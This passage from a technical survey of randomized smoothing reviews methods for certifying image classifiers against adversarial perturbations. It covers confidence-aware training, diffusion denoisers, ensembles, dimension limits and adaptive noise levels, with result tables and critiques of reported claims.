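| ACR | 1.723 | 1.751 | 1.778 | 1.788 | 1.789 |

Jeong and colleagues conclude that the method works best without a restriction. However, eight steps of length 1 cannot go further than 8, so the last two columns describe the same procedure and the difference between them is noise. The results show that a longer reach helps until mixed images are 4σ away, but not whether going further would help or hurt.

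In a last experiment, Jeong and colleagues followed the line from each CIFAR-10 test image to a distant adversarial example and recorded where the prediction changed. They report that SmoothMix improves the balance of confidence between the two ends. This confirms that the training has its intended effect, but the network was trained on the same kind of path, so the result is weaker evidence of robustness than the certified radii.

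### Confidence-aware training

SmoothMix and consistency regularisation treat every training image by the same rule. Jeong, Kim and Shin argue that a network can't make all images equally robust, and that demanding a large radius for a difficult image may cost accuracy on others. Their method, CAT-RS, sets the demand for each image according to its vote share, that is, the share of noisy copies that the network currently classifies correctly. One training step has four parts:

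1. Run the network on four noisy copies of the image and compute the vote share.
2. Draw a number K from 0 to 4, by tossing a coin four times that lands heads with a probability equal to the vote share.
3. Apply the ordinary loss only to the K copies with the lowest loss, or to one copy if K is 0.
4. If K is 4, add a second loss. Shift each of the four noise samples by a distance of up to 1 to make the network's output as wrong as possible, and train on the worst result.

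On a difficult image, some noisy copies may be unrecognisable, and a network that has to classify them correctly can only memorise the noise. Step 3 usually drops these copies. On an easy image, hard copies are too rare, so step 4 searches for them. If the network errs on one noisy copy in a thousand, 150 passes over the training set with four random copies each would produce on average only 0.6 errors for that image. Yet raising the correct class's vote share from 99.9% to 99.99% would increase the certified radius from 3.09σ to 3.72σ.

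If the network classifies all four copies correctly, the image always gets the second loss. The probability falls to 0.75⁴, or 32%, with three correct copies and to 6% with two. Four votes give a crude estimate of the vote share, but the estimate takes no extra computation because training needs the copies anyway.

Jeong, Kim and Shin first train a separate network with Gaussian noise at σ = 0.25 and record how its votes on each training image divide among the classes. The second loss in CAT-RS uses these vote shares as its target instead of the plain label, so it requires less confidence on images where the separate network's votes are more divided.

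The results on CIFAR-10 were better than those of SmoothMix at all three noise levels:

| Training | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.50 | σ = 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothMix | 0.553 (77.1%) | 0.737 (61.8%) | 0.773 (45.1%) |
| CAT-RS | 0.562 (76.3%) | 0.757 (62.3%) | 0.815 (43.2%) |

At σ = 0.50, CAT-RS certified more images than SmoothMix at every radius, and over five runs its mean ACR was 0.753 with a standard deviation of 0.003. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 3.3 points higher than that of the consistency network with weight 20, and its certified accuracy at large radii was nearly equal. This is a clearer improvement than SmoothMix had achieved.

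CAT-RS improves less at σ = 1.00 than the comparison with SmoothMix suggests. Jeong, Kim and Shin call SmoothMix the previous best method at that noise level, but they also report a higher ACR, 0.790, for SmoothAdv. The published combination of SmoothAdv and consistency regularisation had already reached 0.816. CAT-RS does not improve on that ACR, though its accuracy on unaltered images is 1.5 points higher.

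On ImageNet at σ = 1.00, CAT-RS had an ACR of 1.071, against 1.047 for SmoothMix. It classified 44% of unaltered images correctly, the same as Gaussian training and more than SmoothMix's 40%. On CIFAR-10 images with ordinary damage such as blur, fog and compression, its accuracy at σ = 0.25 was 70.1%, compared with 67.7% for SmoothMix, 64.4% for Gaussian training and 63.7% for SmoothAdv.

Methods that trade accuracy for radius are easiest to compare at equal accuracy. On MNIST at σ = 1.00, Jeong, Kim and Shin varied the strength of three methods, and each had one network with about 94% accuracy on unaltered digits:

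| Training | Radius 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 94.1% | 78.5% | 42.4% | 22.1% | 1.735 |
| SmoothMix | 94.0% | 78.3% | 44.9% | 28.7% | 1.820 |
| CAT-RS | 94.1% | 78.9% | 46.2% | 28.1% | 1.819 |

Here SmoothMix clearly outperforms consistency regularisation and performs almost the same as CAT-RS. CAT-RS has a higher ACR only at stronger settings, where accuracy on unaltered digits is about 93%.

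The contribution of selecting images is also uncertain. On a smaller CIFAR-10 network at σ = 0.50, Gaussian training had an ACR of 0.523. Adding the second loss for all images, easy or difficult, raised it to 0.694, and the complete method reached 0.710. About nine tenths of the gain came without steps 2 and 3, although the targets still differed between images. With plain labels as targets, the complete method reached 0.701. These scores come from single runs and 1,000 test images, too few to be sure of such small differences.

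Training took 25.3 hours on CIFAR-10, about three times as long as consistency regularisation. To produce the targets, the separate network also has to classify 10,000 noisy copies of each of the 50,000 training images. At the certification speed that Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019, this would take about 21 hours on one graphics card. The same targets work for every noise level, so a developer needs to compute them only once per dataset.

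## 2020 to 2023: denoisers and ensembles as base classifiers

SmoothAdv, consistency regularisation and SmoothMix train a single network to recognise noisy images. Theorem 1 holds for any base classifier f, so a developer can also build f from several networks, including ones that other people trained for other purposes.

### A denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier

An ordinary classifier usually fails on noisy images, but another network can remove most of the noise first. Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, put such a denoiser, D, in front of an existing classifier, f_clf, which they left unchanged. The base classifier is then

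f(x + ε) = f_clf(D(x + ε))

CERTIFY counts the votes of the combined denoiser and classifier, and the certificate covers the smoothed version of the pair, not f_clf alone. Earlier defences used denoisers to remove the attacker's change, and stronger attacks broke those defences. Here the denoiser only has to remove Gaussian noise, whose distribution the developer knows. A poor denoiser lowers p_A and shrinks the radius, but it can't make the certificate unsound.

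D can be trained to minimise the squared difference between D(x + ε) and the clean image x, but Salman and colleagues got better results with a stability objective, which penalises D whenever f_clf gives the denoised image a different class from the clean one. The label is f_clf's prediction on the clean image, so the training images need no human labels. To save computation on ImageNet, they trained with the squared difference first and then fine-tuned with the stability objective. These denoisers left strange artifacts in the images but gave larger certified radii.

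The stability objective needs gradients from f_clf, which someone using a commercial service doesn't have. In that case, Salman and colleagues trained the denoiser on other classifiers and relied on the result carrying over. They report the following certified accuracies for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, with the best noise level at each radius:

| Base classifier | ImageNet, 0.5 | ImageNet, 1.0 | CIFAR-10, 0.25 | CIFAR-10, 0.5 |
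|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, no denoiser | 4% | 0% | 7% | 3% |
| Denoiser trained on other classifiers | 31% | 12% | 45% | 20% |
| Denoiser trained on this classifier | 33% | 14% | 56% | 41% |
| Network with Gaussian training | 52% | 39% | 59% | 45% |

Denoised smoothing with access to the classifier came close to Gaussian training on CIFAR-10. Salman and colleagues describe its results as almost as good in general, but on ImageNet it trailed by 19 points at radius 0.5.

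They also certified four public image-recognition services, from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai, without knowing what models these used. To limit the fees, they used 100 test images and 100 noisy copies of each. With 100 copies, the certified radius cannot exceed 0.38 for σ = 0.25. Denoising improved certified accuracy on all four services. Each certificate holds only while the provider keeps the same model.

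### A pretrained diffusion model as the denoiser

Salman and colleagues trained a separate denoiser for every noise level, a drawback noted in *Certified PEFTSmoothing* (2024). Diffusion models avoid this because they learn to denoise images at many noise levels, which lets them generate images by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues used a published diffusion model as the denoiser and a published classifier behind it, without training either.

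The one technical difficulty is that diffusion models don't simply add noise to an image. They also shrink the image, so that at time step t the model expects

√a × x + √(1 − a) × (Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1)

where a falls from about 1 to about 0 as t increases. (Carlini and colleagues write α for a, but here α is the failure probability.) Randomized smoothing produces x + ε, with noise of standard deviation σ. Multiplying this by √a gives the right image part and noise of standard deviation σ√a. The two kinds of noisy image match when aσ² = 1 − a, or

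σ² = (1 − a)/a, and therefore a = 1/(1 + σ²)

Diffusion models use pixel values from −1 to 1, a range twice as wide as the usual one, so σ = 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale becomes 1 in this formula. Then a = 1/2, and the noisy image has to be multiplied by √0.5, or 0.71. In the noise schedule that Carlini and colleagues give as an example, a reaches 1/2 about halfway through the process. Classifying one noisy copy takes four steps:

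1. Find the time step t at which a has the required value.
2. Add the noise to the image and multiply the result by √a.
3. Run the diffusion model once at step t, and take its estimate of the clean image.
4. Give this estimate to the classifier.

The certification procedure stays the same, except that radii measured on the −1-to-1 scale have to be halved.

### One denoising step or many

A diffusion model normally runs hundreds of steps. At each step, it estimates the clean image, mixes this estimate with the current noisy image, and adds a little fresh noise. Carlini and colleagues stopped after the first estimate. This saves a great deal of computation, since certification repeats the denoising thousands of times. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) notes that the full process takes more computation as t grows.

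The single step also gave the classifier better images than the full process did. The first noisy copy contains all the available information about the original, and each round of fresh noise can only destroy some of it. The first estimate is blurry but mostly faithful, while the full process produces sharp images by adding details that weren't in the original, which sometimes belong to another class.

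The fresh noise seems to be the problem, rather than the number of steps. Carlini and colleagues also tried a sampler that adds no noise and runs the diffusion model 35 times per image. On CIFAR-10 images with σ = 1.00, it raised an ordinary Wide-ResNet's accuracy from 35.8% to 53.8%, and a larger classifier's from 50.8% to 54.0%. These are accuracies on denoised images, not certified accuracies, and certifying with this sampler would take far longer. A deterministic sampler can't add information about the original image either, but it may put the information into a form the classifier recognises.

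A diffusion model used for a single step does the same job as the denoisers of 2020, but does it better, partly because it trains on many noise levels. In a comparison on CIFAR-10 images with σ = 0.50, the classifier reached 60.1% accuracy when the diffusion model had trained only at that noise level, 68.1% when it had trained on three levels, and 72.3% when it had trained on the full range.

### Results, and the larger models behind them

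On ImageNet, the diffusion model had 552 million parameters and the classifier, BEiT, had 305 million. BEiT reaches 88.6% accuracy on ordinary images and had trained on more data than ImageNet. Carlini and colleagues certified 1,000 images and compared the results with published scores:

| Radius | Denoised smoothing, 2020 | Best earlier method | With diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 57.0% | 71.1% |
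| 1.0 | 14% | 44.6% | 54.3% |
| 1.5 | 6% | 39.8% | 38.1% |
| 2.0 | not reported | 30.4% | 29.5% |
| 3.0 | not reported | 23.4% | 13.1% |

The gains at small radii are larger than those from any of the training methods. Accuracy on unaltered images was 82.8% at σ = 0.25, compared with 67% for Gaussian training. Carlini and colleagues say their method outperforms earlier ones at radii up to 2, but their table supports this only up to 1.

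They suspect that the method falls behind at large radii because the diffusion model generates content that was not in the image when the noise is strong. The smaller number of samples probably contributes too, since they used 10,000 noisy copies per ImageNet image and earlier work usually used 100,000. With σ = 1.00 and α = 0.001, certifying a radius of 3 requires at least 9,997 correct votes out of 10,000, or 99.97%. With 100,000 copies, about 99.9% would be enough.

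An obvious objection is that the improvement comes from bigger models and more data. BEiT and the diffusion model together have over 30 times as many parameters as the ResNet-50 of the earlier papers. Carlini and colleagues answered the part about data with an experiment on CIFAR-10. There, the diffusion model has 50 million parameters and had trained on CIFAR-10 alone. They paired it with a vision transformer (ViT) of 87 million parameters, which had trained on a larger version of ImageNet, and with a Wide-ResNet of 36 million parameters, which had seen only CIFAR-10. They also fine-tuned both classifiers on denoised training images:

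| Classifier | Extra data | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | Yes | 76.7% | 63.0% | 45.3% | 32.1% |
| ViT, fine-tuned | Yes | 79.3% | 65.5% | 48.7% | 35.5% |
| Wide-ResNet | No | 70.6% | 55.7% | 40.0% | 26.1% |
| Wide-ResNet, fine-tuned | No | 76.7% | 63.8% | 49.5% | 36.4% |
| Best earlier method | No | 71.0% | 60.4% | 52.4% | 39.8% |

The fine-tuned Wide-ResNet beats every earlier method without extra data at radii of 0.25 and 0.5, so extra data can't be the whole explanation. It loses at the larger radii. Among methods with extra data, the lead at 0.25 is doubtful, because the table in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* lists SmoothAdv with unlabelled images at 74.9%, while SmoothAdv's designers had reported 80%.

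The experiment doesn't settle the question of model size. The Wide-ResNet and the diffusion model together have about 50 times as many parameters as a ResNet-110, and the comparison didn't include an equally large network trained directly on noisy images. There was also no corresponding test on ImageNet. The size also makes certification slow. At the reported 825 noisy CIFAR-10 images per second, certifying one image with 100,000 noisy copies takes about two minutes.

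The objection may not matter much to a developer. Jeong and Shin (2023) argue in *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* that large pretrained classifiers are now easier to obtain than networks specialised for noise, and denoised smoothing can use each new classifier as it appears.

### Fine-tuning and several noise levels

Fine-tuning helps because denoised images differ from the ones the classifier trained on, a change in inputs called covariate shift. But plain fine-tuning can also teach the classifier wrong labels. If the diffusion model turns a very noisy image of a cat into a convincing image of a dog, the classifier is still trained to label it a cat.

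*Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) uses the classifier's confidence to select denoised copies that still show the original content. It adds an adversarial loss only for images whose copies all pass this test, much as CAT-RS applies its second loss only to easy images. Certification is unchanged. *Certified PEFTSmoothing* adapts a large pretrained classifier to noise by training only a small number of parameters.

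Since one diffusion model serves every noise level, a developer can also run several smoothed classifiers with different σ without extra training. Jeong and Shin arrange them in a cascade. According to *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, the cascade always chooses the largest noise level that certifies the image, which may not give the largest radius. For example, a 60% vote at σ = 1.00 gives a radius of 0.25, while a 99% vote at σ = 0.25 gives 0.58.

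### Why an ensemble wins more votes

In *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021) built the base classifier from k networks with the same architecture and training method but different random seeds. Each network scores the same noisy copy of the input. The ensemble averages these scores for each class, and the class with the highest average gets that copy's one vote.

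To see why this helps, take one image and let z be the gap between a network's scores for the top class and the runner-up. The gap varies from one noisy copy to the next, and the vote goes to the runner-up whenever z is negative. Suppose that each network's gap has mean c and variance v, and that the gaps of any two networks have correlation ζ. The variance of a sum is the sum of the k variances and the k(k − 1) covariances, each of which is ζv. Averaging divides the sum by k and its variance by k², so

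variance of the average gap = (kv + k(k − 1)ζv)/k² = v × (1 + ζ(k − 1))/k

The mean stays at c. The variance would fall to v/k if the networks were independent (ζ = 0) and stay at v if they were identical (ζ = 1). For values of ζ in between, it approaches ζv as k grows. For any ζ below 1, averaging three networks gives two thirds of the possible reduction and averaging ten gives 90%, which fits the finding that three to five networks bring most of the benefit.

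Horváth and colleagues apply the factor separately to variation from the noise on the image and variation from the randomness of training, each with its own ζ. An ensemble's output therefore varies less both between noisy copies of an image and between training runs.

When the gap varies less, it falls below zero for fewer copies. Suppose the gap follows a bell curve, only two classes matter, and each network alone gives the top class 90% of the votes. Zero is then 1.28 standard deviations below the mean. With ten networks and ζ = 0.5, the variance falls to 55% of its original value and the standard deviation to 74%, which puts zero 1.28/0.74 = 1.73 standard deviations below the mean. The top class's vote share rises to 96%, and the certified radius grows from 1.28σ to 1.73σ. But if the wrong class usually scores higher, averaging makes it win more often.

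The argument holds without the bell curve, because Chebyshev's inequality guarantees a vote share of at least 1 − (variance/c²) for two classes under any distribution. In the example, this lower limit is weak but rises from 39% to 66%. Horváth and colleagues checked the bell-curve model on 50 small CIFAR-10 networks. The model fitted very well at σ = 0.25 and reasonably well at σ = 1.00, where the assumption that scores respond linearly to the noise began to fail.

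### Gains and costs

The following results are for CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.50, with single ResNet-110 networks and ensembles of ten:

| Training | ACR, one network | ACR, ten | Radius 0 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.535 | 0.648 | 65.8% → 69.0% | 22.0% → 29.8% |
| Consistency | 0.708 | 0.756 | 63.2% → 65.0% | 36.0% → 38.6% |
| SmoothAdv | 0.707 | 0.730 | 52.6% → 52.4% | 37.2% → 38.8% |

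The gain is largest for Gaussian training, probably because the other methods already make the network's output less variable. Horváth and colleagues report improvements of 5% to 21%, but the improvement for SmoothAdv was 3% here and 1% at σ = 1.00. On ImageNet at σ = 1.00, ensembling three consistency networks raised the ACR from 1.022 to 1.108.

These scores come from 500 test images, but a repeated experiment supports them. At σ = 0.25, single ResNet-20 networks trained with consistency regularisation had a mean ACR of 0.520 (standard deviation 0.005), while ensembles of five had a mean of 0.545 (standard deviation 0.002). Sun and colleagues list Horváth's paper among those that claimed the best ACR without improving certified accuracy at every radius. However, the consistency ensemble in the table had higher certified accuracy than its member networks at every radius tested.

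The best ensembles from Horváth and colleagues certified more CIFAR-10 images than single SmoothMix networks in the comparison by Carlini and colleagues, for example 60.4% against 57.9% at radius 0.5 and 52.4% against 47.7% at 0.75. The small test sample could explain part of the difference. Horváth and colleagues did not build ensembles of SmoothMix networks. A single CAT-RS network later reached about the same ACR at σ = 0.50 as the ten consistency networks.

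An ensemble of k networks takes k times as much compute to train and certify as a single network. Certifying 500 CIFAR-10 images took 4.1 hours with one ResNet-110 and 41 hours with ten. A fair comparison therefore gives the single network ten times as many samples. With Gaussian training, a million samples raised the single network's ACR only to 0.552, far below the ensemble's 0.648. With consistency regularisation, the single network reached 0.752, almost level with the ensemble's 0.756. Much of that increase comes from the larger maximum certifiable radius that extra samples allow, and at radius 1.0 the ensemble still certified 38.6% of images to the single network's 36.4%.

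The computation an ensemble needs can be reduced by using smaller networks. Three ResNet-20 networks with Gaussian training outperformed one ResNet-110, with fewer than half its parameters in total. An ensemble can also skip its remaining networks whenever the first few agree on a noisy copy of the input. In an ensemble of ten, checking for agreement after the first five cut certification time by 37% without lowering the ACR. Horváth and colleagues saved much more computation with adaptive sampling, which stops early when a few samples are enough to determine whether a chosen radius holds.

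Ensembles and denoisers can be combined. Four denoisers in front of a single ordinary ResNet-110 raised the ACR at σ = 0.25 from 0.378 to 0.445, though accuracy on unaltered images fell by about one point.

### Weighted ensembles and repeated passes

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Smoothed Weighted Ensembling*, had already combined ensembles with smoothing. Their method, SWEEN, uses a convex combination of networks and learns the weights by minimising the smoothed ensemble's training loss. They prove that the soft-smoothed ensemble is the weighted average of the soft-smoothed networks, because smoothing and weighting are both averages and can be done in either order.

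This result alone doesn't explain the gain in radius, because it implies that the ensemble's average probability for a class can never exceed that of its best member. An ensemble's vote share can still be higher than that of any member, as in the example above, where ten networks with vote shares of 90% each reached 96% together.

Horváth and colleagues criticise SWEEN for not accounting for sampling error, so that its results describe robustness over a whole distribution rather than certify individual images. The weighted average is still a valid base classifier, so CERTIFY could be applied to it. But learned weights may not improve on equal weights when the networks are similar. In Horváth's tests with ten similar networks, learned weights gave an ACR of 0.538, compared with 0.541 for equal weights.

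Both methods differ from Random Self-Ensemble, which averages several noisy passes of one network. Running one network on more noisy copies of the input makes the estimate of its p_A more precise but doesn't change p_A. Adding networks changes f, so it can raise p_A.

All the networks in an ensemble classify the same noisy copy, so the usual radius remains valid. Averaging one network's scores over m fresh noisy copies and counting the result as one vote would probably also raise the vote share, but the radius would have to shrink by a factor of √m, or about 3.2 for ten copies. This is because Theorem 1 assumes that f receives the image with a single draw of noise, and m independent draws give as much information about the image as one draw with standard deviation σ/√m.

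## 2020 to 2026: limits from dimension and from a single noise level

Better base classifiers raise the top-class probability p_A, but they don't remove two limits of the method. An ℓ2 radius gives little protection against attacks that change every pixel slightly, especially on large images. The developer also has to choose one noise level σ for all inputs, although images differ greatly in how much noise they tolerate.

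### From an ℓ2 radius to a per-pixel bound

Many attacks limit the ℓ∞ norm, which belongs to the same family as the ℓ2 norm:

‖δ‖_p = (|δ₁|^p + … + |δ_d|^p)^(1/p)

where d is the number of values in the image. As p grows, the largest change increasingly dominates the sum, and the limit is the ℓ∞ norm.

Changing every value by s gives an ℓ2 norm of s√d, and no other change with ℓ∞ norm s is longer. An ℓ2 radius of R therefore covers every change with an ℓ∞ norm below R/√d. For other norms with p above 2, one divides R by d^(1/2 − 1/p). An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 converts as follows:

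| | Values d | √d | ℓ∞ radius | In steps of 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 55.4 | 0.0090 | 2.3 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 388 | 0.0013 | 0.33 |

The ImageNet bound is smaller than one brightness step, so it rules out no attacks on 8-bit images. The original ℓ2 certificate is still useful against changes to a few pixels. Researchers often study ℓ∞ attacks of size 8/255. Covering those on ImageNet would take an ℓ2 radius of 12.2, but CERTIFY can return at most 3.81 with σ = 1.00 and 100,000 samples.

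### Other kinds of noise

Cohen and colleagues suspected that other noise distributions would give similar guarantees for other norms. This held for ℓp norms with p below 2, where Laplace noise, for example, certifies changes in the ℓ1 norm. For p above 2, *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) proved that no symmetric distribution improves on the Gaussian rate when the noise for each pixel is drawn from it independently.

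Their argument uses a base classifier f that depends only on the sum of all pixel values. Noise with standard deviation σ on each value partly cancels in the sum, so the sum has a standard deviation of σ√d. An attacker who raises every value by s moves the sum by s × d, so s = σ/√d is enough to move it by one standard deviation. The ℓp norm of this change is σ/d^(1/2 − 1/p), the same rate as in the conversion above. The shape of the noise hardly matters, because the sum of many independent draws is close to a bell curve.

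Kumar and colleagues turn this into an upper limit on the radius that p_A and the runner-up's probability p_B can justify:

ℓp radius ≤ σ/(2√2 × d^(1/2 − 1/p)) × (1/√(1 − p_A) + 1/√p_B)

For a CIFAR-10 image with σ = 0.5 and a vote of 90% to 10%, the limit is 5.1/255 per pixel, while Gaussian noise certifies 2.9/255. Another distribution could therefore improve on Gaussian noise by at most a factor of 1.7. The formula is looser when the vote is nearly unanimous, but Kumar and colleagues prove a tighter limit in that case for a family of distributions that includes Gaussian, Laplace and uniform noise.

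A distribution might still help if networks classified images more reliably under its noise, because p_A would then rise. Kumar and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with noise from several distributions and found that p_A depended almost entirely on the noise's standard deviation.

Uniform noise in a hypercube does worse, even for the ℓ2 norm. If the noise changes each pixel by at most b, the certified ℓp radius is below 2b/d^(1 − 1/p) even when the vote is unanimous. Cao and Gong's 2017 method used b = 0.3 on MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, so its vote shares could not justify an ℓ2 radius above about 0.02.

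*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) extends the result to noise whose values depend on each other. For a certificate to hold for every f, the noisy copies of two nearby images must be hard to tell apart. For ℓ∞ changes of fixed size, the noise variance on at least 99% of the pixels must therefore grow in proportion to d. *Towards Assessment of Randomized Smoothing Mechanisms for Certifying Adversarial Robustness* (2020) derives the same rate with a different proof.

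Blum and colleagues conclude that dividing the ℓ2 radius by √d is almost optimal. This is true of the rate, but the constants leave a large gap. For an ℓ∞ change of 8/255 on ImageNet and a vote of 75% to 25%, Gaussian noise needs σ = 18, and the limit from Kumar and colleagues requires at least 8.6. Either level would destroy any image. The theorem for dependent noise requires only about 0.6. Networks can still classify many images at that level, so the theorem doesn't rule out a useful certificate at this image size, though nobody has found a noise distribution that provides one.

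### Larger images and more noise

Cohen and colleagues had argued that larger images tolerate more noise. Averaging each 2 × 2 block of pixels shrinks a noisy image and halves the standard deviation of its noise. A classifier for the small image could therefore handle the large one with twice as much noise and the same p_A. The ℓ2 radius and √d both double, so the per-pixel bound stays the same.

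Kumar and colleagues confirmed part of this on CIFAR-10 images reduced to 16 × 16 and 8 × 8 pixels. At a fixed σ of 0.12, the networks' accuracy rose so much with resolution that even the per-pixel radius grew.

But the argument assumes that the larger image shows the same thing in more pixels. People usually collect high-resolution images for tasks that need the detail, and averaging removes it. An ImageNet image has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so its ℓ2 radius would have to be seven times larger to keep the same per-pixel bound. At σ = 0.25, Kumar and colleagues found no substantial increase in the median radius from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet. Raising the noise sevenfold wouldn't work, since a fourfold increase in the 2019 experiments cut accuracy on unaltered ImageNet images from 67% to 44%. ImageNet also has a hundred times as many classes, so the comparison doesn't isolate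 the effect of dimension, but it reflects how people use larger images.

### Information beyond the vote share

The limit from Kumar and colleagues applies to certificates computed from p_A and p_B alone. Theorem 1 has to allow for a straight boundary, which further measurements can sometimes rule out.

One such measurement is the slope of the smoothed score. In the earlier one-dimensional example with σ = 1, f returns red in an interval around 0 and blue elsewhere. The blue share at x = 0 is 54%, which certifies a radius of 0.1. With a straight boundary and the same share, the blue share would change at a rate of about 0.4 as x moves, but here the rate is zero by symmetry. Among all classifiers with a 54% share and zero slope, the worst is blue between −0.74 and 0.74 and red outside. Its vote is tied at a distance of 0.43, so knowing the slope raises the certified radius from 0.1 to 0.43.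 In practice, one also has to estimate the slope from samples, which reduces the gain somewhat.

Linyi Li and colleagues (2022) instead proposed double sampling, which measures the vote share under a second noise distribution. In the earlier picture of the plane, a straight boundary with a 90% share at σ = 0.5 would give 74% at σ = 1. If the second share were 85%, the boundary could not be straight, and the radius would exceed 0.64. On real images, the second distribution has to overlap with the first, because noise with σ = 1 lands about twice as far from the image as noise with σ = 0.5, and f can behave differently at the two distances. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) lists double sampling among the few attempts to overcome the dimension limit rather than analyse it.

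Another approach projects the input onto fewer dimensions before adding noise, which is possible because natural images fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values. Changes that the projection removes then don't affect the prediction, so the certified region extends further in those directions. This increases the region's volume but not necessarily its radius, which depends on the direction in which the region extends least.

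A developer might also discard noisy copies that look implausible, or that the network is unsure about, and count votes among the rest. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows that this can produce false certificates. In its example, the input is a single number, σ is 1, and f returns one class for negative numbers and another for positive ones. The developer keeps only noisy copies below −1 or above 1. At x = −0.1, the negative class gets 57.6% of the remaining votes, and the usual formula gives a radius of 0.19, even though the prediction changes at 0, which is 0.1 away.

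The formula fails because the chance of keeping a copy also changes with x. Counting the discarded copies in the total fixes this. The two classes then have 18.4% and 13.6% of all copies, and Theorem 1 gives exactly 0.1. Khilji and colleagues also verified that the class changes at some points inside the claimed radii of a published confidence filter, so the error occurs in practice.

They also show that the usual formula holds for vote shares among the retained copies if the set of retained points is convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. The cube of valid pixel values is convex, so one may restrict the noise to keep every pixel between 0 and 1. The formula stays the same, so any gain in radius would have to come from a higher vote share. For some sets that aren't convex, the older certificate based on Rényi divergence still works. With one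 such filter on a trained image classifier, it certified more images than counting the discarded copies did, with no additional runs of the network.

### Smoothing two sub-images

Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, split each image into two halves. From every block of 2 × 2 pixels, one sub-image takes one diagonal and the other sub-image takes the other. Each has its own classifier and its own noise, and the method adds up the two vote shares for each class. (The method shares its name with the unrelated one of 2026 described below. Here it is called sub-image smoothing.)

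If the top class has shares p₁ and p₂ on the two sub-images, the radius is

R = (σ/√2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) + Φ⁻¹(p₂))

An attacker must change the two halves by lengths that add up to at least σ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) + Φ⁻¹(p₂)). The two changes are at right angles, so if the attacker divides this sum equally between them, the whole change has a length of the sum divided by √2. With 90% on both sub-images and σ = 0.5, R is 0.91, compared with 0.64 for ordinary smoothing with the same share.

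This √2 advantage depends on half the pixels being as informative as all of them. If the boundary is straight and depends equally on both halves, each sub-image is closer to its own boundary by a factor of √2, which exactly cancels the advantage. Sub-image smoothing therefore helps only to the extent that neighbouring pixels carry the same information.

On CIFAR-10 with Gaussian training, the method raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 42.4% to 50.2% and accuracy on unaltered images from 76.2% to 83.4%. Much of this gain came from lowering σ by a factor of √2, which the larger radius made possible. The gain at radius 0.5 was only two points with consistency regularisation, and 3.6 points on 500 ImageNet images with Gaussian training. Because the method runs two networks on every noisy copy, part of the gain may be an ensemble effect.

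Xia and colleagues report their largest gain, ten points on CIFAR-10, with a diffusion model as the denoiser. In that experiment they rejoined the noisy halves before denoising, so each classifier received information from both halves. Their theorem assumes that each classifier receives information from only its own half, so it does not cover these scores. They justify rejoining the halves by arguing that the attacker's change hardly affects the denoiser, which is an empirical claim.

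They also present the method as a remedy for an ℓ2 radius that shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. The radius in Theorem 1 does not shrink this way, because it does not depend on d. The bound they cite multiplies 1/√d by the typical length of the noise, σ√d, so at a fixed σ the dimension cancels and the bound stays near 5σ. Their plot shows a decline because they lower σ as the dimension grows.

### Why the noise level should vary, and why it can't vary freely

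The best noise level depends on the image. The following vote shares are invented but typical, with the certified radius in brackets:

| | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.50 | σ = 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear image | 99.9% (0.77) | 99.5% (1.29) | 97% (1.88) |
| Difficult image | 97% (0.47) | 70% (0.26) | 40% (none) |

Using σ = 0.25 for every image certifies the clear one to less than half the radius available to it, while using σ = 1.00 leaves the difficult one uncertified. With the diffusion denoiser of Carlini and colleagues, the best σ varied from 0.125 to 1 across CIFAR-10 test images.

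Theorem 1 does not cover the seemingly obvious solution of choosing σ separately for each input, because it compares two noise clouds with the same σ. If σ depends on x, an attacker can change σ by changing x. For example, an image might be classified as "cat" with a large radius at σ = 0.25 and as "dog" at σ = 1.00. If a tiny change to the image makes the selection rule switch from 0.25 to 1.00, the prediction changes well inside that radius.

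Súkeník and colleagues (2022) showed that in high dimensions, a certification theorem can allow almost no variation in σ between x and x + δ, because the length of the noise vector hardly varies. For an ImageNet image with σ = 0.5, the length averages about 194, with a standard deviation of 0.35. Raising σ by 1% adds 1.9 to the length, more than five standard deviations, so f could distinguish the two noise levels almost perfectly from the length alone. On CIFAR-10, the same 1% increase changes the length by less than one standard deviation.

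The alternative is to keep σ exactly constant around each input. Alfarra and colleagues (2022) and an earlier group built systems that choose the best σ for each new input, store it with a ball around that input, and reuse it for any later input inside the ball. The certificates are valid, but a prediction can depend on which images the system processed earlier. The system can't process inputs in parallel, and an attacker who submits an altered image before the original arrives could influence the σ used for both.

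Lyu and colleagues (2024) returned to differential privacy in *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing*. Privacy theory allows a later step of a computation to depend on the noisy output of an earlier one, as long as the steps share a fixed budget. For two steps with Gaussian noise σ₁ and σ₂, the radius is that of a single σ with

1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²

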